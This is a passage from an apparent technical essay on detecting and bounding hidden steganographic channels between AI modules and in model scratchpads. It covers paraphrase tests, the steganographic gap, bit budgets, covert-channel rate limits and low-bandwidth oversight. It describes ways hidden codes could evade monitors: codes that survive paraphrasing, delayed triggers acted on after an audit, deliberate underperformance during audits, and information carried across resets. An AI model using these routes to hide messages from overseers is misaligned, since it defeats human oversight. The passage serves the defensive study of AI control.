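Researchers created most of the codes described so far. In Anthropic's *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?* (2025), Roger looked for hidden content in a model that nobody had deliberately taught to hide any. The scratchpad is the text in which a model reasons before it answers. Roger collected 10,000 scratchpads with correct solutions to math problems from an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet paraphrase them. He then trained two copies of the base model (the same model before it learned to reason at length), one on the originals and the other on the paraphrases.

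The copy trained on paraphrases and the other copy were almost equally accurate on 1,500 attempts at problems from MATH, a standard test, which suggests that the wording carried no essential information. The reasoning text still mattered, because copies trained to leave the scratchpad empty or fill it by counting upwards did poorly.

Roger used training because paraphrasing a model's thoughts while it reasons might confuse it even if those thoughts contain no hidden code. In a preliminary test, asking the model to divide its reasoning into blocks, without any paraphrasing, reduced accuracy by 7 per cent. A designer who puts a paraphraser between two trained models may therefore lose performance even if neither uses a hidden code, and may first have to train the receiving model on paraphrased text.

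Commenters on *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?* asked how Roger could tell whether the model had no code or the paraphraser had failed to break it. If the paraphraser consistently swapped one form for another, the copy could have learned the swapped code. Roger replied with a rough bound. He judged that paraphrasing had broken at least 20 per cent of any link between form and content, so the accuracy that depended on hidden content could be at most about five times the observed gap, or around 7 percentage points. Reasoning as a whole added more than 50. He would be very concerned by a gap of 5 points in a future model. The bound assumes that accuracy falls in proportion to the share of the code that paraphrasing breaks, which would not hold for a code with built-in error correction.

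Anwar and colleagues report that Anthropic later ran this type of test on Claude Opus 4.6, but they consider the test unreliable whatever the result. If accuracy stays the same, there may have been no code, or the code may have survived paraphrasing, as five of their six codes did under the mild prompt. If accuracy falls, paraphrasing may have removed a code or damaged the reasoning. Roger worries more about codes carried by the meaning of the text, which his method would miss, though he guesses that they are as rare as codes carried by its form.

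The study is still reasonable evidence that one early-2025 model did not depend on the wording of its scratchpad to solve mathematics problems. It is less relevant to a writer and a reader trained together. Joint training rewarded leakage in concept bottleneck models, and joint training with a paraphraser would reward any code that survives paraphrasing.

### Measuring hidden content by its usefulness

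Classical methods for detecting steganography compare a message with ordinary messages. Anwar and colleagues point out that nobody has a sample of a model's reasoning that is known to be free of codes, and that a well-designed code can make messages statistically identical to ordinary ones. They propose examining what a message enables its reader to do instead.

Their measure compares the receiver with a sentinel, a trusted model of similar ability that does not know the code. An auditor sets both a task with a known correct answer Y and some background X, and scores their responses. Let U(Y | X) be the best average score that a given class of readers can achieve without the message Z, and U(Y | X, Z) the best they can achieve with it. The usable information in the message is the improvement:

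I(Z → Y | X) = U(Y | X, Z) − U(Y | X).

The steganographic gap is the receiver's improvement minus the sentinel's:

Δ = I_rec − I_sen.

Suppose the receiver and the sentinel each predict 50 per cent of the loan decisions correctly without a summary. With the summary, the receiver predicts 100 per cent correctly and the sentinel predicts 70 per cent. The receiver improves by 50 percentage points and the sentinel by 20, a gap of 30 points. Dividing this gap by the receiver's improvement gives 0.6, the share of the useful content that only the receiver can use.

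Usable information differs from Shannon information because it depends on what a reader can compute. Encrypting a text preserves its Shannon information but makes it useless to anyone without the key. Conversely, the cart's distance reading is very useful to the receiver although it adds no Shannon information. The data-processing inequality does not hold for usable information, since processing a message can make it easier to use.

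The gap also depends on how much a hidden message helps with the task, whatever its length. A long code irrelevant to the task may produce no gap, while one decisive bit can produce a large one. In the loan experiment, the single bit for nationality produced gaps of 27 to 52 percentage points across the six codes. For the two codes that hid the bit in the text's meaning, the gaps were still 42 and 30 points after aggressive paraphrasing, which showed that the paraphraser had failed. Some of the larger gaps had other causes. One sentinel did badly partly because the summaries were in an unfamiliar style, and its accuracy rose from 48 to 65 per cent when it first rewrote them in its own style.

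Anwar and colleagues also used the gap to train a paraphraser. On a task of tracking coin flips, they rewarded a small model for rewrites that narrowed the gap and penalized it for changing the receiver's answer. The model nearly eliminated the gap by putting the hidden content into a form that the sentinel could use. This partly resolves the dilemma, because a monitor can then read the information and compare it with the declared content. But the training needs a receiver that already uses the code and a task on which the code makes a difference.

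Leakage can occur even when the gap is zero. In another loan experiment, a model learned to write summaries with a positive tone for one nationality and a negative tone for the other. The receiver and the sentinel both predicted 88 per cent of decisions correctly from these summaries, so there was no positive gap, but the tone was undeclared content and affected the decision.

The measure also requires the auditor to intercept messages, replay them to both models and observe the responses safely. It can miss a code if the auditor picks the wrong task or if the receiver deliberately performs badly during the audit. Anwar and colleagues consider delay the main security weakness, because a receiver shows no gap if it stores a hidden instruction and acts on it only after the audit. Separate verification is also difficult because the gap is specific to a particular sender and receiver, so the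 auditor has to measure the pair again whenever a developer retrains either one.

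## Rate limits and accumulation over time

A receiver that remembers earlier messages can assemble a long hidden message from many short ones. A cap on the size of each message therefore limits the total only if the number of messages is also capped. The bit budget is the most information that can cross the interface during the period a safety argument covers. If each message carries at most k bits and the receiver gets at most n messages in that period, the budget is nk bits.

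A small limit on each message can still allow a large total over time. In Roger and Greenblatt's tests, at most about 2 bits per answer got past the paraphraser. At that rate, 1,000 answers can carry 2,000 bits, enough for fifteen 128-bit keys. At 3 bits per kilobyte, a megabyte of text can carry about 3,000 bits. A better code than the ones Roger and Greenblatt tried would raise both totals. The warehouse cart's sender can send one 8-bit message a second, or 230,400 bits in an eight-hour shift.

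Ordinary code has to count the messages and block any that exceed the budget. Otherwise, a sender could raise its own budget by requesting another round of discussion or dividing its task into more steps. If fifty copies of the sender write to one receiver, the count has to include the messages from all fifty.

### The receiver's memory

Suppose the cart's receiver, B, can store m bits. Anything it keeps from earlier messages must fit in those m bits, so its response in a given scene depends on at most m + 8 bits from the interface. With no memory, B has at most 256 possible responses per scene, however long the shift has lasted. With 20 bits of memory, it has at most 2²⁸, or about 268 million. If B stores every message from the shift, a verifier faces 2²³⁰⁴⁰⁰ possible message histories.

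Even a small memory can hide a delayed response. With a 5-bit counter, B could count odd readings and start driving differently after the thirtieth. A verifier who tested all 256 messages with the counter at zero would see nothing unusual. The verifier has to test every combination of message and stored state, or 8,192 cases per scene. A language model's memory includes its current text, its cache and any files it can open, so testing every state is infeasible.

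### What a reset achieves

A reset returns the receiver to the same state before each task. Code outside the model clears its text and cache, deletes its working files and reloads its original weights. If nothing else connects the tasks, the receiver's behaviour in each one depends only on that task's messages. Dividing 1,000 answers into 100 tasks of ten, with a reset after each, lowers the budget for any one task from 2,000 bits to 20.

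Resetting the receiver does not help against an outsider who records its outputs. Suppose A passes a 128-bit key to B at 2 bits per task, and B repeats those bits in its replies to a customer. The customer has the whole key after 64 tasks, even though resetting B erases every piece from its memory. Resetting A as well makes this harder, because A loses its record of which piece to send next. But A can still determine the next piece if it has access to the date or a task number.

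Files that survive a reset can bring old messages back. A verifier can allow for a small file by adding its size to the task's budget, but a 10-kilobyte file of notes would add 80,000 bits. Deleting the file is not enough if a summary of it survives elsewhere. Salem, Paverd and Abdelnabi (2026), in *Position*, point out that a model without memory can still carry information between sessions if its outputs return as inputs, for example in code, emails or retrieved documents. They do not claim that today's models do this on their own.

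A cache can also retain information from text that the model can no longer read. *MEMENTO* (2026) describes a system that has a language model summarize each block of its text, then hides the block and keeps the summary. The cache entries for the summary still depend on the hidden block, because the model computed them while it could read that block. One experiment tested whether a small network could recover a hidden five-digit passcode from such entries. It got 26.7 per cent of the digits right for the model Qwen3-8B and 23.0 per cent for Qwen3-32B, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. On entries computed before the passcode appeared, it did no better than guessing.

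An accuracy of 26.7 per cent on random digits implies that the entries held at least 0.8 of the passcode's 16.6 bits, and a better decoder might recover more. The leak stayed constant as training continued, which suggests that it comes from the architecture. Recomputing the cache from the summaries alone would remove the leak but also hurt performance, since *MEMENTO* credits this hidden information with helping the system outperform methods that restart the model.

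If a developer trains the receiver on records of past tasks, information from all the messages in those records can enter its weights, and a reset that reloads the weights no longer removes it. The budget then has to cover every message in the training data as well as those in the current task.

### Government limits on covert channels

The US Department of Defense's *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (1985), often called the Orange Book, gave guidance on how fast a leak the government could tolerate in computers that held data at several levels of secrecy. The table adds the amount that a channel at each rate could leak.

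| Rate (bits per second) | Guidance | Bits per day | Time to leak a 128-bit key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 100 | "High" | 8.64 million at 100 | 1.3 seconds |
| Below 1 | Acceptable in most applications | 86,400 at 1 | about 2 minutes |
| Above 0.1 | The system should be able to audit its use where possible | 8,640 at 0.1 | about 21 minutes |

The limit of 100 bits per second was the approximate speed of many computer terminals at the time. The Department of Defense reasoned that nobody should call a computer secure if it could leak data as fast as a common device normally displayed data. The limit was not set below 1 bit per second because many slow channels were deeply embedded in the design of such systems, and slowing them further could also slow the system for legitimate users. Auditing could detect serious leaks without that loss of performance.

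Neither reason depends on what an attacker could do with the information. Millen notes that the limits were only guidelines and that the terminals were teletypes, which had become rare by 1999. He also points out that limiting a channel to 1 bit per second would not protect a 512-bit encryption key for long, since the whole key could leak in less than nine minutes.

The National Computer Security Center's 1993 guide to covert channels, which *The Rainbow Books* reproduces, recommends setting limits for each application and gives two examples. The first system processes up to 10,000 satellite images of crops, each about 2.1 million bits. A channel of 10,000 bits per second could leak up to 18 images an hour, less than 0.2 per cent of the total, and the guide treats this threat as negligible. The second system generates 64-bit keys that stay in use for about eight hours. At 0.1 bits per second,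 a whole key could leak in under 11 minutes. Preventing that for eight hours would require a limit of about 0.002 bits per second, and even then half the key could leak in four hours, leaving only 2³² possibilities to try.

The acceptable rates in these two cases differ by a factor of about five million, so a designer of neural modules must consider what the receiver could do with the bits before adopting the Orange Book's limits. The crop example assumes that no single image matters much, and the guide acknowledges that information about where the images came from might need stronger protection.

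### Zero capacity without safety

Moskowitz and Kang argue that even a rate of zero can be unsafe. They define the capacity of a noiseless channel as the limit of log₂|Sₙ|/n as n goes to infinity, where Sₙ is the set of messages that take n ticks (units of time) to send.

They give the example of an error-free channel that carries one bit per use, where each use takes twice as long as the last. The first bit takes 1 tick, the next 2, then 4, then 8. Sending b bits takes 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ᵇ⁻¹ = 2ᵇ − 1 ticks, so the average rate, b/(2ᵇ − 1), tends to zero as b grows. The channel therefore has zero capacity, yet it carries 4 bits in 15 ticks and, given enough time, can transmit any message without error.

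The channel that sends 100 bits in its first tick and then only noise has zero capacity for a similar reason, since its average rate after t ticks is at most 100/t. Although both channels have zero capacity, the burst channel can never carry more than 100 bits, while the doubling channel has no final limit. With ticks of one millisecond, the doubling channel needs about 17 minutes to carry 20 bits and 35 years to carry 40. It can carry 34 bits in a year. A designer could use doubling delays on an interface that modules rarely need, such as one for requesting special permission. Code outside the modules would have to fix when each message is sent, so that timing carried no extra information, and nothing could ever be allowed to reset the delay to one tick.

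Moskowitz and Kang propose a small message criterion to supplement capacity. It specifies what is tolerable in a system in terms of a message's length in bits, fidelity and transmission time.

The amount of information leaked, the time it takes to arrive, and its fidelity can each decide whether a leak matters. A cap of 20 bits rules out sending a 128-bit key but not a 10-bit shelf number. The shelf number is useless to a thief once the goods have left the warehouse. Some messages also survive errors better than others. If noise flips each bit with probability 0.1, and the sender uses no error-correcting code, a 128-bit key arrives intact only about once in 700,000 attempts. An uncompressed photograph with the same proportion of wrong bits would often still be recognizable.

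Moskowitz and Kang want designers to tighten the criterion as the data become more sensitive, but they do not set numerical values. They also want designers to use it together with capacity, because a channel could be too slow to send any dangerous short message in time and still leak a large file over several months.

### Fixed amounts and sustained rates

*A Survey and Taxonomy Aimed at the Detection and Measurement of Covert Channels* (Carrara and Adams, 2016) distinguishes systems that a small, fixed amount of information can compromise from systems that only a sustained flow can harm. Which case applies depends on the harm in question, and the same interface can expose a system to both kinds of harm.

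A rate limit only delays a threat that needs a fixed amount of information. If the cart's sender can switch the receiver to a hidden way of driving, it needs only one bit to do so, and at 0.1 bits per second that bit arrives within ten seconds. Leaking a 128-bit key also takes a fixed amount of information, but a limit on the total number of bits sent can help. A limit of 20 bits would leave 108 bits of a random key unknown, and replacing the key regularly would stop an attacker from combining bits leaked before and after a replacement.

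Covert steering is different because a rate limit can prevent it even if the total number of bits sent over a year is large. Suppose A tries to guide the cart through a crowded aisle towards a place B would not choose, using hidden commands such as "left" or "slower". At two bits per second, A can choose among four commands every second, but at one bit per minute, each command takes two minutes, by which time the cart has left the aisle.

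Some fixed amounts are so large that a rate limit works against them too. The weights of a model with 100 billion parameters, stored at 4 bits each, take up 400 billion bits. Copying them through a channel of 1 bit per second would take more than 12,000 years. The same channel would not protect against the hidden switch, so a safety case that covers several threats has to meet the strictest limit any of them requires.

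### The pump

Limiting a rate usually reduces performance. Moskowitz and Kang write capacity per tick as the largest value of I(X;Y)/E(T), the mutual information between input and output divided by the average time per symbol. A designer can lower capacity by adding noise or slowing the channel.

One example is a database that makes an update only if every user holding a copy of the data votes for it. A user with secret data can signal to the user who requested the update by voting against it for a 1 and in favour for a 0. Suppose thirteen other users also vote. If they always vote in favour, the channel carries one bit per vote. If every user votes against at random 10 per cent of the time, capacity falls to about 0.15 bits per vote, but an update then needs an average of 4.9 attempts instead of one when nobody is trying to leak anything.

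Some defences slow computers much less. According to the 1993 guide in *The Rainbow Books*, "fuzzy time", which gives programs a clock with random errors, slowed a VAX computer by only 5 to 6 per cent. Another channel exists because computers number new processes in sequence, so one program can tell whether another has started a process. Its capacity is 10 to 500 bits per second in most systems, but assigning the numbers at random can make this negligible with almost no loss of speed.

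Kang and Moskowitz (1993), at the US Naval Research Laboratory, proposed a device in *A Pump for Rapid, Reliable, Secure Communication* for the common case where a "low" process may send data to a "high" process but must not receive any back, because the high process holds secrets. The low process needs confirmation that its messages have arrived. If the high process confirms them directly, it can leak information by replying quickly for a 0 and slowly for a 1.

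The pump sits between the two processes. It stores each message from the low process in a buffer and sends the confirmation itself. It then delivers the message to the high process and deletes its copy once the high process confirms receipt. As a result, the high process does not directly control when the low process receives a confirmation.

If the pump confirmed every message immediately, the buffer would fill whenever the high process fell behind. The pump therefore delays its confirmations by random amounts that depend on a moving average of the high process's recent response times. This slows the low process to roughly the speed at which the high process can accept messages. If the average covers 30 responses and the high process delays one of them by 60 milliseconds, the average rises by only 2 milliseconds, which the random part of the delay can easily hide.

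The high process can still signal by responding slowly for many messages in a row, so the pump reduces the timing channel without closing it. Moskowitz and Kang call the pump "quasi-secure" and say that it does not reduce performance when the two processes respond at about the same speed. They also say that it makes even a very short message difficult to send quickly, as the small message criterion requires. Kadloor, Kiyavash and colleagues (2012) later derived an upper bound on the capacity of the remaining channel in certain situations. The laboratory built the device, but *The Pump* (Kang, Moskowitz and Chincheck, 2005) describes difficulties with manufacturing and certification.

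A pump between neural modules A and B could support a claim that influence runs only from A to B. If A can observe how long B takes to accept each message, B can send information back through those delays. Confirming every message after a fixed delay would remove this channel, but without a buffer the delay would have to allow for B's slowest response. If B usually takes 20 milliseconds and occasionally 2 seconds, A would have to wait 2 seconds every time. A pump would let A work at close to B's average speed, and the verifier would add the remaining backward leak to the bit budget. The messages from A to B would still need their own cap, because the pump delivers their content unchanged.

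## What a limit on bits can prove

Counting the bits that cross an interface helps a verifier only if it supports a conclusion about behaviour. The strongest such argument needs no assumptions about the sender. It holds even if the warehouse cart's sender, A, sees everything, uses a hidden code and chooses each message to cause as much harm as possible. If there are few possible messages, and the receiver, B, almost never fails on random ones, then A can rarely make B fail.

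### From random messages to the worst sender

A situation is everything except A's message that affects what B does, including the scene, B's memory and any random numbers B uses. A verifier draws situations at random, as they occur in the warehouse, and for each one gives B a message chosen uniformly from the 2ᵏ possible k-bit messages. Let p be the probability that B fails, for example by hitting something.

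For a situation s, let n(s) be the number of messages on which B would fail. A random message then causes a failure with probability n(s)/2ᵏ. Averaging over situations gives p = E[n(s)]/2ᵏ, so there are 2ᵏp bad messages per situation on average. The worst sender knows s and picks a bad message whenever one exists, so B fails exactly when n(s) is at least 1. The share of situations with at least one bad message cannot exceed the average number of bad messages, which gives

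P(B fails with the worst sender) = P(n(s) ≥ 1) ≤ E[n(s)] = 2ᵏp.

This is a union bound, which adds the probabilities of bad events and ignores overlap between them. Suppose in one scene in a million, exactly one of the cart's 256 messages leads to a crash. Random messages then cause one crash in 256 million runs and the worst sender causes one in a million, so the bound is exact. If all 256 messages lead to a crash in that scene, random messages and the worst sender both cause one crash in a million runs, and the bound is 256 times too high.

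The verifier has to choose messages uniformly at random, because a test with A's own messages could miss one that A almost never sends. If the test picks messages unevenly, the factor 2ᵏ becomes 1/q, where q is the probability of the rarest message. If the rarest 8-bit message appears once in ten million runs, the factor rises from 256 to ten million.

The bound is useful only if p is well below 2⁻ᵏ, which is about 0.4 per cent for a one-byte message. If B relies on A to judge distance, it can meet this condition only after a separate check has shown that A never overstates the distance, as in assume-guarantee reasoning. The verifier can then limit its sampling to the messages that this guarantee permits.

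### The description-length theorem

Statisticians use the same bound to control errors in data analysis. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) studies analysts who choose what to test next on a dataset after seeing earlier results from it. Such an analyst can overfit, which means finding a pattern that exists only in that sample.

Their theorem considers an algorithm A that reads a random dataset S and outputs one of |Y| possible results. For each result y, let R(y) be the set of datasets on which the next analysis would go wrong if it started from y. If P(S ∈ R(y)) ≤ β for every fixed y, then

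P(S ∈ R(A(S))) ≤ |Y| · β.

To apply the theorem to modules, let S be the situation, y the message and R(y) the set of situations in which B fails on that message. With k bits, |Y| = 2ᵏ. The theorem holds for any distribution of situations. It uses β, an upper limit on the failure rate for each message, whereas p is the average failure rate over all messages, so the bound with p is at least as tight.

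Dwork and colleagues also cover sequences in which each step can depend on all earlier results. The factor is then the product of the number of possible results at each step, |Y₁| · |Y₂| · … · |Yₘ|. Three one-byte messages give a factor of about 17 million. After ten seconds, the cart's sender has sent 80 bits and the factor is about 10²⁴, so no feasible test could show a low enough failure rate.

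If nothing connects the tasks, failure probabilities add instead of multiplying. For 1,000 separate tasks with one byte each, the chance of any failure is at most 1,000 × 256p, or 256,000p. This bound holds only if B starts each task in the same state and earlier messages don't affect later situations. Resetting B's memory every second would not be enough for the cart, because the speed B sets in one second affects where the cart is in the next. A could use harmless-looking messages to steer the cart into a position where a bad message exists.

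Limiting how often A can send an unusual message also keeps the factor small. SparseValidate, a method from Dwork and colleagues, lets an analyst ask yes-or-no questions about reserved data. If nearly all the answers are the same, a short description specifies the whole exchange. A designer could apply this to 1,000 yes-or-no messages by having code outside A block every "no" after the fifth. That leaves about 8.3 trillion possible sequences, which is 43 bits instead of 1,000. An alarm that A can raise at most once in an eight-hour shift, at any second, carries only 14.8 bits.

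Mestel proves a general result about this difference for deterministic systems with finitely many states, in which two parties may take turns acting. The total information one party can get about the other's actions grows either logarithmically with the running time, as it does for the single alarm, or linearly. Mestel considers logarithmic growth safe and linear growth dangerous, and gives an efficient algorithm for determining which one a system has. A designer could run the algorithm on the code that controls an interface, but not on the networks themselves, which have far too many states.

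### Noisy interfaces

If the interface adds noise, the number of possible messages can overstate the sender's influence. *A New Approach to Adaptive Data Analysis and Learning via Maximal Leakage* (Esposito, Gastpar and Issa, 2019) replaces |Y| with a factor based on maximal leakage. For an interface, this factor is at most 2 to the power of its min-capacity in bits. If noise flips each bit of the cart's byte with probability 0.1, the factor is 1.8⁸, or about 110, compared with 256 without noise. Leakage from successive messages adds up, so the factors multiply as before. The failure rate β now refers to the noisy messages B receives, and the verifier has to test B on those.

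A limit on average information gives weaker protection. Dwork and colleagues consider a bad event that would have probability δ if the message were independent of the situation. If the mutual information between the message and the situation is k bits, the probability can still be as high as k/(2 log₂(1/δ)). With δ = 2⁻¹⁰⁰ and k = 1, that bound is 1 in 200, whereas a min-capacity of 1 bit would keep the probability at or below 2⁻⁹⁹. The difference arises because the average can be small even when rare leaks are very large, as with the program that reveals a whole key one time in eight.

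### How many tests it takes

Suppose a verifier wants to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that B fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 situations. Without a hostile sender, this takes 2,995 randomly drawn situations with no failure, because 0.999²⁹⁹⁵ is just under 0.05. To get the same guarantee against the worst sender, the verifier can try every possible message in each of those situations. The table shows how many runs this requires and how long they take at 1,000 runs per second.

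| Bits per message | Possible messages | Runs | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 256 | 767,000 | 13 minutes |
| 10 | 1,024 | 3.07 million | 51 minutes |
| 20 | 1.05 million | 3.14 billion | 36 days |
| 30 | 1.07 billion | 3.2 trillion | about 100 years |
| 64 | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 5.5 × 10²² | 1.8 trillion years |

Each additional bit doubles the computation required, and a target ten times as strict multiplies it by ten. More computers can help at 20 or even 30 bits, since the runs are independent. They cannot make 64 bits feasible, although that is narrow for a neural interface (eight codes from a 256-entry codebook).

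The verifier could instead test random messages and apply the 2ᵏ bound, but this takes just as many runs. With 10 bits, p has to be below about one in a million, and showing this requires about 3 million runs without a failure. Trying every message is usually better. Suppose B crashes in one scene in 10,000 whatever message it gets, which is well within the target. B would then have a 74 per cent chance of passing a test of every message in 2,995 scenes. In 3 million random runs, it would crash about 300 times, so the verifier could not establish the guarantee. Random messages are better when a situation cannot be repeated exactly, as in trials with a real vehicle.

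The situations also become less useful as tests each time they are used. If a developer sees where B failed, retrains it and tests it again on the same situations, B may have learned only those situations. Esposito and colleagues mention evidence of this from machine-learning competitions, where contestants' scores on a reused test set differed from their scores on a fresh one.

The description-length theorem limits this problem if the developer learns only whether B passed. Before the tenth attempt, the developer knows only that B has failed nine times, so each attempt has only one possible history to allow for. Ten attempts raise the chance of wrongly passing B from 5 per cent to at most 50 per cent. To keep the total at 5 per cent, the verifier would need 99.5 per cent confidence in each attempt, which takes about 5,300 situations instead of 2,995. If the developer sees the details of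 each failure, the safe course is to draw new situations.

### Alternatives to trying every message

A proof can cover many messages at once. Suppose a verifier is checking the cart's messages from 100 to 255 in a given scene. The verifier feeds the whole range into B and computes, layer by layer, the lowest and highest value each unit could take. If the highest computed speed is safe, this one calculation proves B safe for all 156 messages. The computed range is usually wider than the true one, so the check can fail even when B is safe. If it fails, the verifier splits the range and checks each part separately.

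This approach suits a narrow interface because the designer knows exactly which messages are possible, while nobody has an exact description of every scene. The verifier can therefore sample the scenes and prove safety over the messages. For a 30-bit interface, this would take about 3,000 proofs instead of 3 trillion runs. The time each proof takes depends on B, and may be too long for a large network.

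A designer can also make B easier to check. Suppose driving slower is always at least as safe, and B's architecture guarantees that a larger distance reading never lowers the speed. The largest permitted message is then the worst one in every scene, so the verifier needs one run per scene instead of up to 256. Dividing a message into independent parts helps too. If a 30-bit message consists of three 10-bit fields that separately control the cart's speed, lights and loading arm, the verifier can test each field alone with 3,072 runs per scene, or about 9.2 million in total. This works only if every failure comes from a single field, because the test would miss a crash that requires both a high speed and an extended arm.

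Researchers are also looking for ways to estimate very small failure rates without testing every case. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes a plan from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which would build an estimator of how often a model causes a catastrophe, make it impossible for an adversary to fool, and train the model until the estimate is acceptably small. This is still a research plan, but if it succeeded, it could replace much of the testing in the table.

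### The min-capacity theorem

So far B has been a fixed module that the verifier can test. A result from computer security covers the case where B may do anything with the message, including cooperate with a hostile A. It limits what B can gain from information it does not already have.

Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2012), in *Measuring information leakage using generalized gain functions*, assign a gain g(w, x) to each action w when the secret is x. A gain might be 1 for guessing a password and 0 otherwise, or it might be the value of stolen goods. Kawamoto and colleagues give the example of an attacker who is allowed several guesses. If π(x) is the prior probability of each secret, the best expected gain without a message is

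V = max_w Σ_x π(x) g(w, x).

With a message y, the receiver can choose a different action for each y, and the best expected gain is

V′ = Σ_y max_w Σ_x π(x) p(y|x) g(w, x).

The theorem is that V′ ≤ 2ᶜV, where C is the min-capacity. We can prove it by replacing p(y|x) with its largest value over all x, which cannot lower the sum as long as no gain is negative. The new sum is V times Σ_y max_x p(y|x), and that factor is 2ᶜ by the definition of min-capacity. The theorem therefore holds for every prior and every non-negative gain function, so a verifier does not have to know what an attacker wants.

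Suppose a package worth €100 is on one of two shelves with equal probability. A thief who can search only one shelf expects to gain €50. A one-bit message identifying the correct shelf raises this to €100, a factor of 2, which is the most that one bit allows. If the package is instead on the left shelf three times out of four, the thief expects €75 without the message and €100 with it, a factor of only 1.33.

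The bound that a one-bit message can at most double the expected gain is guaranteed only if no outcome is a loss. Suppose a thief can search one of two equally likely shelves, gaining €100 from the right one and losing €90 on the wrong one. The expected gain is €5 without a message and €100 with a one-bit message that identifies the right shelf, an increase by a factor of 20. A verifier can restore the bound by adding €90 to every outcome, which makes the two expected values €95 and €190.

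The factor by which a leak multiplies an attacker's chance of success does not by itself determine how serious the leak is. In a later paper, *Additive and multiplicative notions of leakage, and their capacities*, Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues describe a system with 1,000 users, each of whom has a random 10-bit password. A program picks one user at random and reveals that user's name and password. The chance of guessing all the passwords rises from 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ to 2⁻⁹⁹⁹⁰, which is still negligible. The chance of guessing one password, with the attacker free to choose the user, rises from 1 in 1,024 to certainty. Both chances rise by a factor of 2¹⁰. For this reason, Alvim and colleagues also study the difference between the chances before and after the leak. A safety case should likewise state the final probability of harm as well as the factor.

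The bound also covers secrets that the interface's specification never mentions. Bordenabe, McIver and colleagues (2016), in *Compositional security and collateral leakage*, give the example of a user whose password is one of three letters and must be changed to a different one. Someone looking over the user's shoulder then sees a letter that is not the new password, which raises the chance of guessing the new password from 1/3 to 1/2. Because the new password had to differ from the old one, the chance of guessing the old password also rises from 1/3 to 1/2, and the user may still use it on another account. Both increases equal the largest factor this leak allows, 1.5. Bordenabe and colleagues show that a verifier can bound such collateral leaks without knowing which other secrets are involved.

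For neural modules, the theorem is strong only when B lacks information it needs to cause harm. A budget of 20 bits, for example, still leaves a random 128-bit key practically impossible to guess. But B can crash the cart by driving fast, whatever message it gets, so V is already close to 1 and multiplying it by 2ᶜ gives no useful limit. A verifier worried about a crash has to test B itself and rely on the union bound.

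### What the argument assumes

A safety argument based on testing B and counting bits holds only if A influences B solely through the message. Each overlooked bit doubles the bound on B's failure rate, so a timing channel with 1,024 distinguishable delays (10 bits) would raise a bound of 1 failure in 1,000 to more than 1, which guarantees nothing.

The bound also requires test situations to be drawn as they occur in deployment. A situation includes the state of B's memory and everything B can observe, such as the date and the weather. If some situations are up to r times as likely in deployment as in the test, the bound on failures grows by a factor of r. The test gives no bound for a situation that never occurs in it.

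Failures have to be reproducible, meaning that B is as likely to fail in deployment as in the test when the situation and message are the same. B can behave randomly if it draws its random numbers in the same way both times. To try 1,024 messages in one situation, the verifier must restore B to the same state before each run, which is easy in simulation and very hard with a physical cart. If B can detect a test from some detail of the simulator, the test and the deployment are different situations, and the verifier has learned little about deployment.

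The verifier also needs a correct test for failure. A collision is easy to detect, but a subtle fault in a program that B wrote may not be. If the test catches each failure with a probability of 10 per cent, the verifier can conclude only that failures occur in fewer than 1 in 100 situations, rather than fewer than 1 in 1,000. If the test never catches a certain kind of failure, such as damage that appears a week later, B could fail that way every time and still pass.

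Finally, the property has to concern B alone, as "B never hits anything" does. The argument can't prove that the cart treats all customers alike, because of codes such as A's even-odd code. It also doesn't cover harms that arise only when several modules act together.

Engineers have the most control over the first of these conditions, because they can build an interface with few paths around it and inspect the result. Matching the test situations to deployment and recognizing failures are problems for any test of a neural network. A cap on bits removes the need to predict what the sender will do, but it does not solve these two problems.

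### Low-bandwidth oversight

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has proposed an AI design whose safety depends on inputs being small enough to check. The design is part of iterated amplification, a training method in which an overseer answers a hard question by splitting it into easier ones and passing those to copies of itself. A model then learns to imitate the whole group, and the process repeats with that model's help.

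The overseer may be a person or a model that imitates one. In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano worries about attacks, which he defines as sequences of messages that make an agent stop behaving cooperatively. For example, a clever argument might persuade the overseer to sabotage the work. Adding more copies of the overseer does not help, because the same argument would persuade all of them.

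Christiano proposes splitting every question until no copy receives anything complex enough to contain an attack. This is low-bandwidth oversight, as opposed to high-bandwidth oversight, where each copy can read long documents. He measures the complexity of a query Q as −log μ(Q), where μ(Q) is the probability that a particular random process produces Q. The design is secure if the simplest attack is more complex than the simplest queries the group needs, and if good behaviour by each copy leads to good behaviour by the group.

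Splitting a question reduces complexity when a subquestion reveals little about the original. For example, "When did this happen?" could come from asking whether an event caused the Great Depression or whether it resulted from the Spanish flu. By Christiano's rough calculation, if each question has 16 subquestions, each subquestion has to leave out about 5 bits of information about the original. He expects someone to find a better definition of complexity than his.

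Christiano feels fairly safe assuming that 10⁸ queries contain no attack, and fairly unsafe assuming the same of 10³⁰. The smaller number corresponds to about 27 bits, or roughly two words chosen freely from a vocabulary of 10,000, and the larger to about 100 bits, or roughly seven and a half words. He doesn't know where between the two attacks would begin to appear.

He also estimates how much work it takes to search for attacks. One person who writes a query every 30 seconds produces about 200,000 in a working year, and ten people produce 2 million. He suspects that people who deliberately look for attacks would find them at least 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling would. Ten people could then match 20 million to 2 billion random queries in a year, so checking 100 million seems feasible to him. A random sample of 100 million would still miss some queries, since one that comes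 up on average once in 100 million draws has a 37 per cent chance of never appearing in it.

This design restricts the receiver more than a cap on the cart's interface does. In the cart, B sees the aisle as well as A's message, so a verifier has to test every message in thousands of scenes. If the overseer sees only the query and always starts in the same state, only the query varies, so a developer could record the answers to all 100 million queries in a table and check the table instead of the overseer. The developer would not need to sample situations, so the check would leave no statistical uncertainty about how a copy responds to a permitted query.

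The main objection is that some tasks may not divide into such small pieces. Christiano gives the example of translation, which he credits to Wei Dai. A person who has learned French from many examples can translate a sentence but may be unable to explain how, and so be unable to split the task into steps for others. Under low-bandwidth oversight, no copy would read the whole sentence, and the translation would get worse. After enough rounds of splitting, the group might know no French and could only suggest looking in a dictionary.

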